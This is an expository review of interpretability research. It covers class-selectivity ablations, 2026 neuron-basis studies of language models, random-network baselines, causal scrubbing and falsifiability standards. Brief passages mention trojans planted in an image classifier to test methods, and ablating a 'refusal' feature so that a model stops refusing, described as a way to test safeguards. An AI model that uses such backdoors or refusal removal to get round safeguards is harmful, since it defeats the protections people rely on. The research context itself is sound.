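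Any penalty during training might improve accuracy by discouraging the network from memorizing its examples, so the 2-point gain is weaker evidence than it seems that selectivity was harmful. The claim that networks can do without most of their selectivity is better supported, but it covers only class selectivity. The curve neuron that a search by class would miss has an index near 0, so the penalty hardly affects it. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about feature-selective neurons, the subject of the position paper's four graded hypotheses.

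Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, later qualified the result in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They followed a 50-layer network through 90 epochs, or passes through ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few. Heavily penalizing selectivity in those layers (*α* = −20) from the start of training damaged the network's accuracy, but applying the same penalty from the end of the first epoch onward had almost no effect. They suggest that selective neurons are a crude shortcut that the network uses early in training and later stops relying on.

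The position paper's statement that networks "do not need to learn class selectivity" is therefore too broad. A trained network can do without most of its selectivity, but a network prevented from developing it in the first epoch learns less well. It is less certain that selectivity itself is what matters in that epoch. At *α* = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, about as much as the loss of a network guessing at random among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). Ranadive and colleagues also cite evidence that other disturbances early in training, such as wrong labels, do lasting harm. An equally heavy penalty on some other property would have been a useful control.

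### What the strong hypothesis can separate

The limits of ablation also prevent the strong hypothesis in the position paper from separating necessity from sufficiency, although Leavitt and Morcos say it does. Both of its ablations, of curve-selective neurons and of a curve-selective direction, remove something from a trained network. If accuracy falls, that network relied on whatever the researcher removed. Comparing the two may show whether it relied more on single neurons or on combinations, but that compares two kinds of necessity. To test sufficiency, the researcher would have to keep the curve neurons and ablate the rest. To find out whether a network must learn curve neurons at all, the researcher would have to penalize them during training. The hypothesis begins "If feature selectivity in single neurons is necessary to maximize test accuracy", but its experiments can test that only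 for the network being ablated.

Ablation can test sufficiency if the researcher removes enough neurons. Amjad's group came close to such a test in the third layer of their CIFAR-10 network. Removing about 70 active neurons left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Leavitt and Morcos concluded that researchers should focus on properties that exist across neurons. Many did, often by training sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons that are easier to interpret. In 2026 several groups went back to studying the neurons of language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their neurons add to a running sum that later layers use as input.

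Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested both sufficiency and necessity. Their task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used an attribution method to pick out a small set of neurons, a circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. They then measured how much of the model's preference survived:

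faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the strength of the preference for the right verb. If the whole model scores 4, the model with everything ablated scores 0, and the circuit alone scores 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the same ratio close to 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to ideal on both tests. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

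This weakens one reason for abandoning neurons as units of study. It fits the rest of the 2020 advice reasonably well, since the explanation is still a pattern across some 200 neurons and no single neuron is taken to represent the model. Arora and colleagues also tested a narrow grammatical skill, using sentences built from four templates.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. The essay also describes an image classifier with an improved architecture, in which 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.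 This classifier is closer to the networks of the 2020 debate, but the finding does not contradict the earlier results, since Ranadive and colleagues had found that class-selective neurons do matter in the last part of an image network.

By the 2020 standard, the difficulty is deciding what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on this and on how many weak activations one includes. The essay describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", and treats such growth as one job with offshoots. That may well be right, but a researcher looking for a link between two things can usually find one. The 90% figure therefore needs a baseline, such as how often raters see one job in a random mixture of two neurons' inputs.

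Cammarata's colleagues followed with experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which shows that the model's performance depends mostly on strong activations. It doesn't show that the model can do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the weakest neurons differ from token to token. Nor does it show whether a neuron is selective or has a single function.

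Their tests of written descriptions bear more directly on the three assumptions. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though this test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, replacing an ablated neuron's activations with predicted ones where it fires strongly undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This links the description to the neuron's effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines, which are needed to tell whether neurons look more orderly than random directions.

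*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, extended the sparsity test to 23 models. The test fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. An explanation of a single prediction could therefore become longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is easy to describe.

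The expert neurons may also be less selective than they appear, according to the reply. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the routing, because each expert receives only tokens that are already alike. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to John the Evangelist. These inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This rate is per case, so a neuron could still add different concepts in different cases.

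They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. This is the 2026 finding closest to the redundancy that complicated the early ablation studies, and it supports the advice to look across neurons. A companion post on safety applications, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

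The 2020 claim was that image networks could reach high accuracy with little class selectivity in their neurons. The 2026 experiments neither strengthen nor weaken that claim, because they examine trained language models and do not test what those models needed in order to learn. A direct test would train a language model with a penalty on some form of selectivity, starting after the early phase that Ranadive's group identified, and compare its loss with that of a model trained under an equally heavy penalty on something else.

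## How alignment researchers judge interpretability claims

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, hope that interpretability will reveal flaws that a model's outputs do not show. A plausible but wrong explanation could do real harm, because people might trust a model because of it. Many now ask for tests that could refute an explanation, much as Leavitt and Morcos did in 2020, but there is little evidence that the idea came from their paper.

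### Who cites the paper

The clearest case of direct influence is *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026). In it, Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that researchers could evaluate models by their internal mechanisms as well as their outputs, provided that claims about those mechanisms are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They cite Leavitt and Morcos on falsifiability and apply the pair's 2020 standard to current work. They judge that causal and mechanistic methods meet it better than heatmaps do, because those methods more often yield hypotheses that are "weakly to moderately falsifiable".

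Lee and colleagues also say that changing a feature with these methods often affects several behaviors, and that the same change can have different effects on similar inputs. Several features may influence the same behavior, with no principled way to tell which is the true cause. They rate four families of methods on their three requirements, and none meets all three. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and fail on reproducibility.

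These ratings are the authors' impressions and don't follow a scoring rule. They also rate the falsifiability of methods, whereas Leavitt and Morcos graded hypotheses. The same autoencoder can be used to support a vague claim, such as "this feature is about honesty", or an exact one, such as a predicted drop in accuracy, so a single grade for the method is a poor measure of how falsifiable either claim is.

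The paper seems to have had less influence elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, which seeks step-by-step causal explanations of what a network computes. But they cite Leavitt and Morcos only in a footnote, as an overview of the older, pre-mechanistic field. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) do not cite the paper in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works. They still argue, similarly, that interpretability techniques "generate hypotheses - not conclusions" and that researchers should test predictions, quantify uncertainty and stop showing only their best examples. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, also left the paper out of a 2023 reading list of critical works on interpretability.

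The influence of the saliency-map randomization tests by Adebayo's group is easier to trace than that of Leavitt and Morcos's paper, because researchers have adapted the tests to language models and cite them as the source of the idea.

### Comparing a model with a random one

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders with 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, and let only 32 be active at once. A layer with 512 dimensions would therefore have 32,768 features. That is too many to describe by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions and then score them automatically.

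Heap and colleagues tested whether such scores can distinguish a trained model from one that has learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of each. Two had weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained weights, and the third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so no word had a consistent meaning. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and checked whether a language model, given a feature's description, could distinguish correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones.

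For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart for the smallest model. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

Heap and colleagues did find another measure that separated trained models from random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. An autoencoder trained on a random network seems to find mostly individual words. These features are real, since traces of the words survive the random weights,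 but the network didn't learn them.

Heap and colleagues want random networks to become a routine control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which cites their work, examines the related question of whether these autoencoders beat random baselines.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this control to interpretability in general. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that researchers should test every finding against an explicit alternative, such as a network with the same architecture and random weights. They would run the same method on *B* randomized copies and count how many score at least as well as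 the real model:

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 copies does as well, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. Many of these copies take little compute to make, so the test is practical for large models too.

The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, were much better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. A likely reason is that words such as "terrible" reveal the sentiment, and a random network preserves enough information about the words for a probe to use.

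In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the model's word embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the final layer, while trained layers raised it slightly. Leavitt and Morcos asked for this kind of baseline. It shows that the trained layers added geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

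### Predicting which activations can be swapped

An explanation can outperform a random-network baseline and still be wrong about the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so ablating either one alone doesn't change the output. One researcher could report that A alone explains the network and another that B alone does, and both explanations would pass the ablation test.

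Causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in 2022, can refute both. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram, matching each of its parts to a part of the network and stating what information that part carries.
2. The diagram implies which activations can be swapped. If a part carries only whether a noun is plural, its activation for "parents" should be replaceable by its activation for "doctors". If the explanation gives a part no role, an activation from any input should do.
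3. The researcher makes these swaps at random, working backwards from the output.
4. The researcher compares the network's average performance after the swaps with its original performance and with chance.

Take the explanation that B alone matters. It implies that A's activation can come from any input. If 0 and 1 are equally common, then in a quarter of cases the input is 0 but A's activation comes from an input of 1, and the output is wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Since chance is 50%, the explanation recovers only half of the network's performance:

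(75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5

The correct explanation, that A and B both copy the input, permits swaps only between inputs with the same value, so accuracy stays at 100%. This comes close to a strong hypothesis in Leavitt and Morcos's (2020) sense, because the explanation yields a numerical prediction that the researcher can compare with a baseline.

Averages can hide errors that cancel out, which is a known weakness. Suppose a language model's preference for the right verb averages 4, and the explanation ignores a part that adds 3 for half of the sentences and subtracts 3 for the other half. Swapping that part's activations at random leaves the average at 4, so the explanation gets a perfect score on average preference even though it omits something that affects every sentence. Comparing the results sentence by sentence would reveal the error, because about half of the swaps change the preference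 by 6.

Causal scrubbing may itself be an independent rediscovery. A reader commenting on *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a post in a series by Casper, suggested that causal scrubbing closely resembles work by Geiger, Icard and Potts that safety researchers had not engaged with deeply.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Swapping activations supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. One is that the swap does not activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing.

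| What Lin and Liu looked for | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| A causal claim in the abstract | 0 explicit with a stated basis, 2 explicit without one, 8 implicit |
| Assumptions in the main text | 0 with a dedicated section, 6 with partial discussion, 4 with none |
| A falsifiability test | 0 with a test, 3 with only a sensitivity analysis, 7 with neither |
| A performance score used as causal support without stating the assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

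Both papers that avoided the last fault were about how such scores can mislead. Lin and Liu also show how an unstated assumption can lead to error. Researchers had attributed behavior to individual autoencoder features, which assumes that the features are the model's own units. Leask and colleagues (2025) later found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

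The audit is weak evidence about the field because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them. It found no falsifiability tests in the ten papers, but that doesn't mean their claims were unfalsifiable. Bricken and colleagues (2023) was coded "no" even though it included a test that could have failed. According to Heap and colleagues, the paper compared a trained one-layer model with a random one and found that their description scores differed.

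In Lin and Liu's follow-up, two coders assessed 30 papers. They agreed on falsifiability 77% of the time but on the disclosure of assumptions only 57%. Lin and Liu report that none of the papers had a section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found one. Lin and Liu accept that their case for disclosure rests on the logic of causal claims, not on how often papers fail to disclose their assumptions.

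### Testing a claim about refusal

Chat models decline some requests, such as requests for instructions to build a bomb. Suppose a researcher finds an autoencoder feature that is active when a model declines, and claims that it "represents refusal". As it stands, this is close to the vaguest of the 2020 paper's graded hypotheses. A stronger version would make several predictions:

- Ablating the feature makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, in proportion to how active the feature was, and has a larger effect than a random change of the same size.
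- Adding the feature makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- Neither change does much to the model's other abilities.

If any of these predictions failed, that would count against the claim that the feature represents refusal. The researcher also needs to test a rival explanation, for example that the feature detects harmful topics. Ablation might not separate the two, because a model that no longer notices harm will also stop refusing, but other inputs can. A news report about a bombing contains harm but nothing to refuse, while a request to phone a restaurant is harmless but a model that can only write text has to decline it. If the feature is active for the news report and inactive for the phone request, it probably detects harm. The researcher should decide whether declining the phone request counts as refusal before running the test, not after seeing the result.

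The claim also depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls refusal. Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on one chat model's activations, using chat data for some and web text for others, and tried to rebuild the refusal direction from each autoencoder's features. Only the autoencoders trained on chat data could rebuild it from relatively few, interpretable features.

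Lee and colleagues describe this result as a refusal feature from chat data that failed to generalize to web text. The original post's title, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, suggests a different lesson, that the features an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. The experiment therefore counts against treating one autoencoder's features as a complete list of what the model represents, but it does not refute the claim that the model has a refusal direction. If a researcher searched only the web-text autoencoder and found no refusal feature, the failure may reflect only the wrong method, which is the same problem the 2020 paper's weak hypothesis has.

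### Whether falsifiability is enough

Casper objects that a test can be quantitative and falsifiable but still useless to an engineer, and he includes some of his own earlier work in this criticism. He wants researchers to judge methods by how well they help people predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs, guide changes to the model, or replace it with something simpler. In 2023 he and his co-authors planted 12 trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, in an image classifier. They then measured how often nine methods helped people identify the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better methods, people chose correctly less than half the time on average.

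Leavitt and Morcos would probably welcome this experiment, since they also wanted researchers to run human tests of any method meant to help people. But a method can be useful even if its interpretation of a feature is wrong. If ablating the "refusal" feature stops a model from refusing, an engineer can use it to test the model's safeguards, whether the feature represents refusal or harm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a practical benchmark needs a baseline, because without one a method can appear useful by chance. Practical tasks are a good way to choose between methods, but they cannot replace a test of what a particular feature represents.

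A different problem arises when two explanations are both falsifiable and neither has failed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms, both apparently valid. They treat falsifiability as a condition that every valid explanation must meet, and use other virtues to choose among those that do. The most important are simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. They define the last with a score:

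*hv*(*E*) = log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. Suppose the refusal claim fails on poems, and a defender adds "except in poems". If the exception improves the fit by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to state, the score falls by 7. The score thus penalizes ad hoc exceptions, which can protect even a strong hypothesis from refutation. Leavitt and Morcos left this problem largely to separate checks of the method. The penalty is hard to calculate in practice because different measures of complexity can rank the same explanations differently. Deciding between A and B in the tiny network also requires another experiment, since the two explanations are mirror images of each other and therefore equally simple.

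Leavitt and Morcos disagree with Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, about how much careful observation can establish. They list work that he and his colleagues published in 2020 among research that relies only on visualization or qualitative properties. But in *Zoom In*, also published in 2020, Olah's group argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. This is the kind of causal prediction Leavitt and Morcos wanted, so the two sides disagree more about whether the published evidence met the standard than about the standard itself.

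In a 2024 essay, *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Adam Jermyn argued that observation can be strong evidence by itself when it reveals structure that could not be an artifact of the method. Leavitt and Morcos gave intuition a smaller role, as a source of questions that experiments then answer. Heap and colleagues' work on random networks supports their caution. The features found in those networks had clear descriptions, and an observer could easily have mistaken them for something the model had learned. But observation also helped to expose the mistake. Heap and colleagues had noticed that many autoencoder features respond to only one or a few words, so they measured entropy, and this was the measure that distinguished trained models from random ones.
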